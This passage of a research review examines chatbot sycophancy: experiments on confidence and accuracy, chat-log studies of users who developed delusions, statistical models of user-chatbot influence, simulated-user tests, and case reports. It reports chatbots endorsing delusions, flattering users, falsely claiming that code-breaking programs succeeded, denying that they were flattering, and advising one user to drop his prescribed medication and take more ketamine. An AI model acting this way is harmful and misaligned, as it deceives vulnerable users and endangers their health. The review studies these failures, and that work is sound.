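One reason is that people have usually already thought of some arguments for the option they prefer, so three more may add little, while a single argument against it may be new to them. Participants who had made a mistake on the comprehension questions, and so had more to learn, moved nearly twice as far from their leanings as the others, though this difference could be due to chance. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate, which random changes of mind would not have done. More time to think does not explain the effect either, since the effect was no larger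 in tasks where people took longer.

A chatbot can explain how an investment works or calculate the payoff from a game, but its information about a personal dispute comes only from the person describing it. It can point out that the other person may have seen things differently, but it can't supply their side of the story, so it may have less information to counteract the sycophancy. In the 30-task experiment, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by only 0.07 standard deviations in tasks with a moral or social element. This effect was not significantly different from zero, but it was also not significantly different from the effect in the other tasks.

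The studies also varied agreement by very different amounts. The live chats about real disputes compared opposite verdicts, and the difference between endorsement and disapproval was roughly 0.6 standard deviations, judging from the width of its confidence interval. In the 30-task experiment, replacing the ordinary chatbot, which mostly agreed, with one that agreed somewhat more moved the average participant only about 0.09 standard deviations towards their initial leaning.

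Neither result necessarily applies to the other kind of advice. Conlon and Schwardmann say that their findings do not rule out harm on topics closer to people's identity or self-image. Their participants also had little reason to care about their initial leanings, which they had formed just after reading the task. Someone who has resented a relative for years might respond differently to agreement.

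### Novices and everyday tasks

Sycophancy can be more harmful when users need the chatbot to correct their mistaken ideas. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 undergraduates new to machine learning fix two programs, each with four planted errors. Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, with 10 to 15 minutes per program.

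Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% improvement was not significantly better than leaving the program alone. Results varied widely between students, but the difference between the chatbots was significant.

Before and after each task, students also used a slider to rate 12 statements about the program, from certainly false to certainly true. The less sycophantic chatbot made them less sure of their mistaken beliefs, while the sycophantic one produced no significant change. These ratings show mainly that sycophancy left misconceptions uncorrected, though Bo and colleagues conclude that it can reinforce them. In the number puzzle by Batista and Griffiths, too, the harm from agreement came mainly from the lack of correction.

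The students' behaviour helps explain why the sycophantic chatbot was so unhelpful. A similar share of their questions to each chatbot was based on a misconception, and they relied on both about equally often. But following bad advice made up about 47% of their work with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with about 3% with the other. One student asked about a problem the program did not have, received code to fix it and then spent several exchanges trying to get that code to run.

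This experiment measures the total effect of sycophancy, including the effect of the false statements it produces. An automated judge compared the two chatbots' answers to 80 questions containing misconceptions. It rated the less sycophantic chatbot more accurate on 68% of them and the sycophantic one more accurate on 23%. The two did not differ significantly on questions without a misconception, so the falsehoods came from sycophancy and not from weaker general ability. The experiment cannot show how much harm agreement would have done without the falsehoods.

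Bo and colleagues also set up the experiment to create plenty of opportunity for sycophancy. They asked the students to write down their theories about the errors and encouraged them to start from those. In pilot tests, students who simply asked what was wrong with the code revealed so little of their own thinking that both chatbots behaved alike. Another model with access to the solutions had also identified the student's misconceptions for the comparison chatbot, so it was better than most at spotting mistakes and probably corrected more of them than an ordinary chatbot would have.

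Experience with chatbots may offer some protection. Sycophancy lowered the accuracy of students' beliefs, weighted by confidence, by about 22 points among those who used chatbots less, but only by an estimated 4 points or so among heavier users. This is weak evidence because the study had only 24 students, but Conlon and Schwardmann found something similar among their 1,510 participants. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between opposite leanings by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, and by 0.10 among the rest. Frequent users may be better at discounting agreement or at getting useful information, though they may also differ in other ways.

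In everyday tasks, the effects were smaller. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of their four chatbot versions. People ended with a more extreme opinion in 19% of discussions with the version that put accuracy first, and in 26% to 28% with the others. Opinions changed almost equally often with all four. Compared with the version without special instructions, the accuracy-first version also moved people towards disagreeing with the policy. It may have corrected one-sided enthusiasm, or it may have tended to argue against proposals whatever the user thought, in which case it would not be a fully impartial comparison.

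Another 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining to a shop about the wrong headphones and the other to a property manager about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from the chatbot. All four groups improved. People who had used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 in the other groups, but the final emails did not differ detectably in quality. A complaint email is fairly easy to write, so there may have been few serious mistakes for a flattering chatbot to overlook.

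These studies also show why telling people they are wrong does not always correct them. One student in the debugging experiment was convinced that a program could not have a particular fault, and the less sycophantic chatbot told the student directly that it did. The student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as unreliable for giving it. In the policy discussions, people rated their trust in the accuracy-first version at 3.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.26 for the version without special instructions.

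Although lower trust makes disagreement less persuasive, the accuracy-first version still reduced people's confidence more often than the ordinary one did. But a user who trusts agreement more than disagreement will drift towards her existing view even if a chatbot gives her equal amounts of each, so removing sycophancy from the chatbot would not remove all false confidence.

### How much agreement users want

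Users' preferences matter for false confidence because they affect which chatbots people return to. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. In the imagined disputes with varied tone and in the live chats, they were also 13% more inclined to use the adviser again after endorsing replies. Many described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the debugging experiment, 17 of the 24 students did not notice that one of the two chatbots was more agreeable, and some blamed their poor results with the sycophantic one on their own questions.

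Asking people to choose between chatbots directly gave a similar result. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say their chosen chatbot gave the most useful advice.

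But people do not seem to want unlimited agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task, and this choice took effect for a small number of them. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in respect, satisfaction or trust between the ordinary version and the two they had instructed to flatter.

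These findings are consistent with each other if people like agreement up to about the level ordinary chatbots already provide. Disapproving, challenging and strictly neutral chatbots agree less than that, so people prefer sycophantic ones. Making an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic then adds little to its popularity. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models on the same opening messages and found that all of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments, with no clear trend since 2024. Developers who follow users' preferences would thus have little reason to make their chatbots either much more sycophantic or impartial.

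### Advice over three weeks

Nearly all of these experiments measured the effect of a few minutes of conversation, but the models predict that false confidence builds up over many rounds. The best evidence on repeated use comes from a trial reported in the same paper as the choice between three chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, all running on GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, each at least seven turns long. The researchers chose topics in which someone was considering or had done something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help a friend, so that agreement could do harm.

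People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those who talked to the challenging one, but no more certain than those who talked to the neutral one. This pattern would also appear if sycophancy had no effect and being challenged made people less sure. Certainty did not grow over the three weeks in any group, which is evidence against the idea that agreement steadily makes the average user more certain.

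The paper's results on certainty are not entirely consistent, however. In a separate experiment, 391 people had a single conversation about a personal problem and then rated the support they received. The sycophantic chatbot scored 0.39 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for providing confidence and clarity about what to do next. People may credit a chatbot with making them feel sure even if it hasn't made them surer of their views. In the three-week trial, users of the sycophantic chatbot did report stronger intentions to act on its advice.

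The trial also did not find the inflated self-image that Rathje and colleagues observed after short political conversations. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one did not significantly change how people rated themselves against the average person or how willing they were to admit they might be wrong.

Sycophancy could still affect beliefs indirectly by making people less inclined to seek other opinions. In another experiment in the paper, with 592 people, those who had discussed a problem with the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had talked it through enough, by 0.26 standard deviations. By the end of the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. In the models, evidence from outside the conversation can stop a false belief from sustaining itself, so losing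 other opinions could affect beliefs more than any single reply. But people with the sycophantic chatbot did not spend less time with others, and the trial did not measure whether they heard fewer opposing views.

The chatbot also kept no memory between the twelve conversations, and participants picked a topic from a list each time. A person who returns every day to the same theory, with a chatbot that remembers it, might react very differently. A handful of participants could also have become much more certain without noticeably changing the average over 1,364 people.

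## Chat logs of users who became deluded

Chat logs can show what happened to people who talked to a chatbot for months about a single theory, which no one in the three-week trial did. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots, some reached through a support group called the Human Line Project and some through journalists. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. About half of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the chatbot was sentient.

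### How the researchers coded the messages

The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or a chatbot might do in a message. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, then scored how well each code fitted each message, using the three messages before it as context. To check these scores, human raters judged 560 messages, 20 for each code. The table shows the codes most relevant to sycophancy, with shares averaged across users.

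| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Flagged messages that most human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised, encouraged or reassured the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Summarised what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed that other people admired the user | 3.6% | 0 of 2 |
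| Explained away contrary evidence | 2.7% | None in the sample |

More than 70% of chatbot messages carried at least one marker of sycophancy according to the paper's results, or more than 80% in its introduction. Both figures are probably too high, because the model flagged many messages that human raters would not have. The samples are too small to correct the percentages, but the share of messages that attributed grand significance to the user could be far below the reported 37.5%.

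These markers also don't establish sycophancy in the sense of replies that depend on the user's view, because a chatbot that praises everyone for everything would score highly on them. Most of them measure validation, which had little direct effect on beliefs in the political experiments. Endorsing a delusion and explaining away contrary evidence are closer to replies that could mislead someone about the facts, but an endorsement may be a hallucination the chatbot would have produced for any user.

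In the logs, chatbots tended to follow the user's lead. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot did the same were 7.4 times the usual odds, and the odds that it claimed or implied sentience were 3.9 times the usual. After a user treated the chatbot as a person, the odds that it claimed sentience were 2.3 times the usual. The comparison is with messages from all the users, so part of the difference may arise because some users had romantic conversations throughout and others had none.

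Conversations also tended to be longer when they included romantic messages, claims of sentience or claims of grand significance. After adjusting for how far into the conversation a message came, the researchers estimated that romantic messages from either the user or the chatbot were followed by more than twice as many messages as non-romantic ones.

This does not show that such messages kept people talking. A message halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages is followed by 500 more, whatever it contains. The analysis adjusts for how far through the conversation each message appears, so it compares only the total lengths of conversations. Romance may prolong a conversation, or long conversations may give romance more time to develop. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities.

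### Four paths of influence

Mehta and colleagues used the same logs to investigate whether chatbots influence deluded users or merely echo them. They released their analysis in April 2026 and have since revised it. They labeled each message 1 if it endorsed a delusion and 0 if it did not. Users endorsed delusions in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs.

Their model assumes that every delusional message leaves behind a hidden influence, which fades as the conversation continues. There are four paths: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, from the user to her own later messages, and from the chatbot to its own later messages. On each path,

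influence now = e^(−λ) × (previous influence + number of new delusional messages)

The decay rate, λ, determines how much of the influence disappears each time the influenced party writes a message. The half-life, ln(2) ÷ λ, is the number of messages that party writes before half of the influence is gone. Influence resets to zero when a new conversation begins.

The model then adds up the two influences on each party. For the average user,

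log-odds that her message endorses a delusion = −2.98 + 1.25 × influence from the chatbot + 1.01 × influence from her own messages

An increase of 1 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The starting value of −2.98 corresponds to a probability of 5%. The equation for the chatbot has the same form, with a starting value of −2.57, or 7%.

The table gives the estimated coefficients and half-lives. The last three columns, calculated from these estimates, show how much one delusional message multiplies the odds that each of the next three messages from the influenced party will endorse a delusion.

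| Path | Coefficient | Half-life | Next message | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 3.51 | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.70 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 2.60 | 2.07 | 1.74 |
| User to herself | 1.01 | 2.40 | 2.13 | 1.76 | 1.53 |

The user's immediate effect on the chatbot is smaller than the coefficient of 5.68, because the influence decays once before it first acts. The 22% that remains by the next reply adds 1.25 to the log-odds. Mehta and colleagues correctly describe the chatbot's influence on the user as longer-lasting than the user's influence on the chatbot, but both fade quickly. By the third message, neither raises the odds by more than about 10%.

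### How one delusional message can multiply

Suppose a conversation has contained nothing delusional until the user announces that she has found a way to travel faster than light. According to the model, the chance that the chatbot's reply endorses a delusion rises from 7% to 21%.

If the chatbot endorses a user's delusional idea, the chance that her next message is also delusional is 16%, compared with 10% if it doesn't. The chatbot's agreement makes a larger absolute difference when a delusion is well established. After a long run of delusional messages from the user, the chance that she continues is about 51% if the chatbot has endorsed none of them and about 72% if it has endorsed them all.

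The chatbot can also keep endorsing delusions after the user stops expressing them. Suppose she announces a delusion once and then drops the subject. The chatbot's next reply has a 21% chance of endorsing a delusion if it endorsed the first one, compared with 9% if it did not. After two delusional replies in a row the chance is 30%, and after four it is 52%, even though the user's original message has almost no direct influence by then. If the run continued indefinitely, the chance would approach about 80%.

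Across the logs, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four influences. It raised the log-odds of a delusional reply by 1.09 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 3. The other three averages were 0.39 for the user's influence on herself, 0.38 for the chatbot's influence on the user, and 0.24 for the user's influence on the chatbot. The chatbot's influence on itself also stayed high for long stretches. It multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by more than 7 in about a quarter of all chatbot messages, whereas the chatbot's influence on the user reached that level in fewer than 1% of user messages.

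These averages depend on both how often each party endorsed delusions and how strongly each message influenced later ones. Chatbots endorsed delusions nearly twice as often as users, which raises the averages for the chatbot's influence on the user and on itself. Frequency doesn't explain why the chatbot influenced itself more than the user, since the same messages produced both effects. The difference arises because a delusional reply has a longer-lasting effect on the chatbot than on the user. Summed over all later messages, one such reply adds about 4 to the chatbot's log-odds of endorsing delusions and about 0.9 to the user's.

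### Is self-consistency a rival to sycophancy?

Mehta and colleagues say that the chatbot's consistency with itself was substantially more influential than sycophancy, which public discussion has largely blamed for delusions. Sycophancy corresponds most closely to the user's influence on the chatbot, which was the smallest influence on average.

But the figure of 1.09 describes what made chatbots write delusional messages, not what made users believe them. In the model, the chatbot's self-consistency can affect the user only by leading the chatbot to send her more delusional replies. The chatbot's messages influenced the user about as much as her own earlier messages did.

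A chatbot also has to express a delusion before it can stay consistent with it. In the example, the user's announcement tripled the chance of a delusional reply, so if the model is right about cause and effect, about two thirds of such replies would not have occurred without the announcement. If the chatbot then repeated the delusion, those later replies would count as self-influence in the model, but they would belong to the total effect of sycophancy because they depend on the chatbot's initial agreement.

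The 7% starting probability means that the average chatbot sometimes endorsed a delusion before either party had done so in that conversation. Some of these replies may be hallucinations, and some may have begun as fiction, since a few conversations seemed to start as role-play and gradually become sincere. Others may still be sycophantic. For example, a user who asks whether her theory might explain gravity has not endorsed a delusion, so an enthusiastic reply would not count as her influence in the model.

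The simulations of a single yes-or-no claim help show how the two causes could combine. A chatbot that sides with the user's first stated opinion, and directs all its later errors towards that side, would behave like the stubborn chatbot in those simulations. At π = 0.5, the stubborn chatbot misled about 50% of undecided users, compared with 31% for the ordinary sycophant. Self-consistency makes sycophancy more harmful here because the chatbot no longer supports the user when she wavers back towards the truth.

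The share of this harm attributable to sycophancy depends on what the chatbot would have done at the start instead of agreeing. If it would have been impartial throughout, sycophancy accounts for almost all of the harm. If it would have picked a side at random and defended it just as stubbornly, it would have misled the same share of undecided users, so preventing the first agreement would change which users became deluded but not how many.

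When a user starts to doubt her earlier belief, a sycophantic chatbot should accept her doubts, while a self-consistent one should resist them. One participant presented articles and other people's accounts that cast doubt on the chatbot's sentience, and the chatbot dismissed them. That looks more like self-consistency than agreement with her latest opinion, though the chatbot may also have been responding to the belief she had expressed for much longer. The statistical model cannot separate these explanations, because it records whether a message endorses a delusion but not which view the message supports.

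### What prediction says about cause

To test whether chatbots influence users, Mehta and colleagues compared the full model with a version without the path from chatbot to user. In that version, a chatbot can echo a deluded user but cannot affect her. They compared the models' log-likelihoods, which measure how probable each model makes the observed labels. The log-likelihood was −128,698.67 for the full model and −130,192.91 for the reduced one. Twice the difference is about 2,988. The full model has three extra parameters, so if the chatbot had no influence, this statistic would exceed 8 only about 5% of the time.

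The result leaves almost no doubt that chatbots' earlier messages help predict users' later ones. But with about 181,000 user messages, even a weak relationship can produce a very large statistic. The same difference means that the full model assigned each user message's actual label a probability only about 0.8% higher on average. A small average is not surprising, since most messages are ordinary and easy to predict. It also doesn't rule out a strong influence at critical moments.

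This kind of evidence is called Granger causality, after the economist Clive Granger. One series of events Granger-causes a second if the second can be predicted better from both their pasts than from its own past alone. Causes come before their effects, so a real influence should usually produce this pattern, but Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that other things can produce it too.

For example, a user might work out a whole theory before opening the chatbot, then reveal it one step at a time. Language models are good at predicting how a text will continue, so the chatbot may state her conclusion before she does. Its message would then predict hers, even though she would have written the same thing if the chatbot hadn't stated the conclusion.

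The subject of a conversation poses a similar problem. Someone might discuss recipes in one conversation and cosmic revelations in another. Delusional messages from both parties would cluster in the second conversation and predict one another even if earlier messages had no influence on later ones. The model has a separate baseline for each user but not for each conversation, so a persistent subject may look like persistent influence. This could inflate the estimates for all four paths, including the chatbot's influence on itself.

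Some of the labels are also wrong. When human raters checked them, they agreed with 75% of the delusional labels on chatbot messages and 67% of those on user messages. The labelling model also saw the three preceding messages, so a delusional context could have made it more likely to label the next message delusional. That would exaggerate how much one message leads to another. The labels also don't measure certainty, since a user can write about a delusion without becoming more certain of it, or stop mentioning it after becoming certain.

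Replies labeled 0 include both those on unrelated matters and those that tell the user she is wrong. The model therefore estimates the effect of an endorsement relative to a mix of neutral and corrective replies. As in the experiments on advice, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of agreement.

The evidence is also limited because all 19 users reported harm and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. The data therefore contain no users who held similar ideas, received similar replies and remained well. Without them, the logs cannot show whether sycophancy was more common in these conversations than in ordinary ones, or what share of people exposed to it become deluded. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers more cases, with 185 reports, 102 of which its raters judged to involve delusions, but it has the same problem because these are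 also reports of harm.

### Replaying the logs to other chatbots

Researchers can show a different chatbot the same conversation, though they can't observe how the user's life would have gone with it. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 users and had newer models write the next reply in each. Each model received the original messages from both sides, with the earlier chatbot's replies, including the delusional ones, presented as its own.

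This directly tests whether chatbots keep endorsing delusions when they seem to have done so earlier in the conversation. The excerpts were chosen because the original chatbot had endorsed delusions, which it did in 85.4% of its replies. The rate was 62.3% for Grok 4.20, 12.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 1.2% for GPT-5.4. A history of delusional replies therefore does not necessarily lead a model to add another, and the strong self-influence found in logs of conversations mostly with GPT-4o may not apply to every later model.

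GPT-4o itself endorsed delusions in only 36.7% of replies when the researchers ran it again. Some drop was likely, since they had selected the worst stretches of the logs. The replay may also have left out instructions or memories of earlier conversations that the original chatbot had, so these percentages could underestimate how often the models endorse delusions in everyday use.

With GPT-5.4, 100 extra messages of earlier conversation raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after adjustment for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. The chatbot's tendency to repeat its own behaviour therefore doesn't explain the whole effect of a long conversation. The extra messages had no clear effect on the sycophancy codes, which mostly capture praise and affirmation. A chatbot can therefore become more likely to accept delusions without becoming more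 flattering.

### Simulated users

In other tests, a second language model plays the user, so researchers can vary one thing at a time. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) varied whether a distressed user had delusions. They based 30 invented characters on features of 40 reported cases and generated 4,200 conversations of 16 turns each with six models. In half of the scenarios, the distressed character also had a delusional belief, such as that the chatbot was a god, and in the matched scenarios the same character was only distressed.

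Without special instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of their replies to deluded characters, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller models. When the characters began to talk about harming themselves or others, OLMo 3 7B, one of the smaller models, directed them to help in 37.2% of replies if they were only distressed, but in 8.3% if they were also deluded. When the researchers asked the models to assess distress first, they detected it almost equally often in both kinds of conversation, so the failure did not come from an inability to detect distress.

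Aquilina and colleagues also separated emotional validation from acceptance of the user's premise. Long runs of emotional validation went with fewer offers of help, both for characters with delusions and for distressed characters without them. Long runs of accepting the premise went with fewer offers of help for the delusional characters (a correlation of −0.44) but more for the others (+0.26). This finding agrees with the experiments in which the content of an argument mattered more than its tone. It also fits the idea that a chatbot stays consistent with claims it has already accepted, although a correlation within conversations can't establish that.

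The results of such tests can depend heavily on when and how researchers run them. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the ChatGPT website and half through the programming interface that researchers normally use. Their measure of harmful behaviour combined sycophancy, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice. On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much of this behaviour as GPT-5. Through the programming interface, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much as it had on the website, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less.

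GPT-5's behaviour also changed over time. When Kirgis and colleagues tested it through the API in August 2025, it showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. When they repeated the test in October under the same model name, the ratio was roughly reversed. If a log records only the model's name, researchers may therefore be unable to tell how sycophantic the chatbot was.

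Simulated users also vary in how much they react to the chatbot. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises an earlier test for using a script that adapted to the chatbot's replies, because this gave the researchers less control over the messages each model received. A fixed script makes models easier to compare, but the chatbot's replies can't affect what the simulated user says next.

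All of these tests measure how chatbots behave, not what people come to believe. Kirgis and colleagues did not calibrate their simulated user on real conversations, and in one test it kept chatting while claiming to be in an ambulance and then in hospital. In the conversations run by Aquilina and colleagues, the instructions required the character's distress to rise at set turns, so it would have risen whether the chatbot endorsed the delusion or challenged it.

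## Case reports and the clinical dispute over cause

Chat logs leave out most of a user's life. Case reports can add details a doctor would ask about, such as earlier illness, sleep, drugs and how the episode ended. Two of the best-known cases began with ordinary use of ChatGPT and turned into delusional spirals in May 2025.

### Two users who suspected flattery

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT since 2024 for spreadsheets and legal advice, according to The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025). In May 2025 he asked it about the idea that people live in a computer simulation. An extract from The New York Times in Longreads (2025) describes the week that followed. The chatbot told him he was waking up from a world that existed to contain him, and he came to believe it. When he listed the drugs he was taking,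 the chatbot told him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine (a dissociative anaesthetic), and have minimal contact with other people. He did all of this. When he asked whether he could fly if he jumped off a 19-storey building, it said he could if he "truly, wholly believed" it, as Gizmodo reports.

eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* reports that when Torres later confronted the chatbot, it replied "I lied. I manipulated" and claimed to have done the same to 12 other people. This confession is no better as evidence than the chatbot's earlier claims, because a sycophantic chatbot can also agree with a user's suspicions.

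Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, spent 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT. Reporters from The New York Times analysed his transcript for an article that DT Next also published as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. On 6 May he asked for a simple explanation of pi. He then criticised how physicists model the world, and the chatbot called his remark "incredibly insightful". Soon they were developing a theory in which numbers change over time.

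Brooks had not finished high school, and he wanted proof. The chatbot wrote real programs to break encryption, and when these made little progress, it falsely reported that they had worked. It then warned him that the world's computer security was in danger, so he wrote to the US National Security Agency and other bodies. When he wondered whether he had attracted attention, it told him that a security agency was probably watching him.

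Brooks asked the chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times. *The Rise of “AI Psychosis”*, by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, quotes one exchange in which he asked "You're not just hyping me up, right?" and the chatbot assured him that it was not. If the chatbot would have denied flattery whether or not it was flattering him, asking 50 times gave him no more evidence than asking once. Chandra and colleagues note that Torres and Brooks both came to suspect sycophancy but kept spiralling, as did a few of the informed users in their simulations.

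Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, ran automated classifiers on the Brooks conversation. According to Futurism, they labeled over 85% of the chatbot's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and over 90% as affirming how special Brooks was. Neither figure shows what the chatbot would have told someone who rejected the theory. When Brooks asked whether it was all a hallucination, the chatbot stuck to its earlier claims and insisted that the work was sound, whereas Torres's chatbot gave in to his suspicions.

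Brooks finally described the theory to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to 0%, and he stopped believing it. But when the reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 short excerpts from the original conversation, both responded much as ChatGPT had. Gemini probably rejected the theory because it received the whole story in a single message, not because it was a more sceptical model.

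Brooks's conversation with the chatbot mixed agreement, praise and invented evidence, so it can't show how much each contributed. But the order of events fits the experiments in which evidence changed beliefs more than praise did. Flattery alone left Brooks doubtful, and he contacted the authorities only after the chatbot reported a successful test.

### Patients whom doctors examined

Cases reported by journalists rarely include a medical examination. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. As the title indicates, the doctors attributed the episode to drugs, but the chatbot may still have made him surer of his delusions or less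 willing to accept treatment.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who heard the voices of ancestors and politicians and had delusions of grandeur. Her parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. It had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She had also had cold symptoms, confusion and total insomnia for a week, and had a slight fever when she arrived. The doctors investigated possible physical causes extensively. Her symptoms resemble the content of the chats, but they would do so whether the chatbot helped cause the illness or only supplied its themes.

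### Reinforcement between user and chatbot

In a classic *folie à deux*, a person with psychosis passes a delusion on to someone close to them. Some researchers now describe a "technological folie à deux". In Mehta and colleagues' summary, the user introduces a delusional idea, the chatbot validates it, the user becomes more convinced, and the cycle continues. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) adds that the chatbot's human-like manner builds trust, and that a social media feed does not reply to its reader in this way.

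The strongest support for a causal link is that chatbots add delusional content of their own. Brooks began with a vague idea about numbers and time, and the chatbot named the theory and added claims of a successful test and of surveillance. A statistical analysis of donated conversations also found that chatbots' delusional messages help predict users' later delusional messages.

Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, object that the term "folie à deux" treats the chatbot as a psychotic partner, which it cannot be. They also point out that the latest editions of the two main diagnostic manuals no longer list it as a separate disorder. Jutla and colleagues prefer the myth of Narcissus, who fell in love with his own reflection. These are good objections to the name, but they don't count against the feedback loop it describes.

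A harder objection is that different replies might not have helped. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work. If agreement and contradiction leave a deluded person equally convinced, the transcript may look alarming even though the agreement made no difference.

### An old illness with new content

Nielsen and Osler doubt that "AI psychosis" is a new disorder. In 1810 James Tilly Matthews believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him, and in 1885 a psychiatrist described a patient who felt tormented by people with a special machine. Later patients built delusions around radio, television and webcams. On this view, delusions now feature chatbots because the people who fall ill talk to them.

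Gruber (2025), a technology writer, applies this argument to Torres. He thinks Torres did not sound well, because he was already taking sleeping pills, anti-anxiety medication and ketamine, and he notes that Torres brought up the simulation himself. Gruber concludes that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was already unwell. Torres and his mother say he had no history of illness likely to cause a break with reality, and insomnia or anxiety would not by itself contradict them.

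But feeding a delusion can also cause harm. The causal question is whether Torres would have become as certain, or acted as dangerously, with a different chatbot. Jutla and colleagues think most reported cases involve people who were already vulnerable, but they argue that even a modest rise in conviction can matter clinically, because a person who still has some doubt may be easier to bring out of a delusion. The chatbot also told Torres to change his drugs, which could have worsened his condition even if it had persuaded him of nothing else.

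The comparison with older media is also limited, because a radio cannot respond to a listener's theory. McGill University makes the same point about books and films. Illness also doesn't explain why some of Brooks's friends got caught up in his discovery. His best friend, Louis, heard about it from Brooks and told him he might be onto something. Louis's excitement, though not a delusion, suggests that the story could persuade people who weren't ill.

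Nielsen and Osler also argue that if chatbots could cause psychosis in healthy people, doctors would probably be seeing far more cases. This counts against a large risk, but a small one could easily go unnoticed. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 in 100,000 people develop psychosis each year without chatbots, and that chatbots add one case per 100,000 users. Among 800 million users, that would mean 8,000 extra cases a year, but the rate would rise only from 30 to 31 per 100,000.

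Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and hallucination. If neither the vulnerability nor the chatbot would have been enough alone, both caused the illness, and it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause.

### A changed sense of reality

Nielsen and Osler think that both sides focus too much on beliefs. People normally rely on others to keep them anchored in a shared world, because others see things from their own position and sometimes disagree. A chatbot seems to offer a second perspective but has none of its own. If a lonely person relies on it heavily, her sense of what is real and ordinary may gradually shift, which they call "existential drift". She may feel a tension between the world she shares with the chatbot and the one around her, or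 she may not notice the drift because the chatbot makes her feel understood.

The idea fits Torres better than Brooks. Torres came to regard the whole world as false and withdrew from people. Brooks held a specific belief that experts could check. He seems to have kept his trust in outside judgement, since he repeatedly asked experts to check the belief and gave it up when another chatbot disagreed.

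Existential drift would also explain why a person might drop the delusion and still feel cut off from everyone else, which a study of beliefs could miss. But Nielsen and Osler call their account of how drift occurs speculative and offer no way to measure drift. They also say that drift need not involve psychosis or delusional beliefs, and that psychosis probably requires other predispositions. Until researchers can measure drift separately from isolation and false belief, they cannot test whether sycophancy causes it.

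### What would tell the explanations apart

The table shows how each kind of evidence would look if chatbots contribute to delusions, and how it would look if the same illness would have occurred without them.

| Evidence | If chatbots contribute | If the illness would have come anyway | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Heavy use comes before the first symptoms | Symptoms often come before heavy use | Early mania can lead to all-night chats |
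| Earlier illness | Risk rises with use among people with similar histories | Use makes no difference once histories match | Early signs may never reach a doctor |
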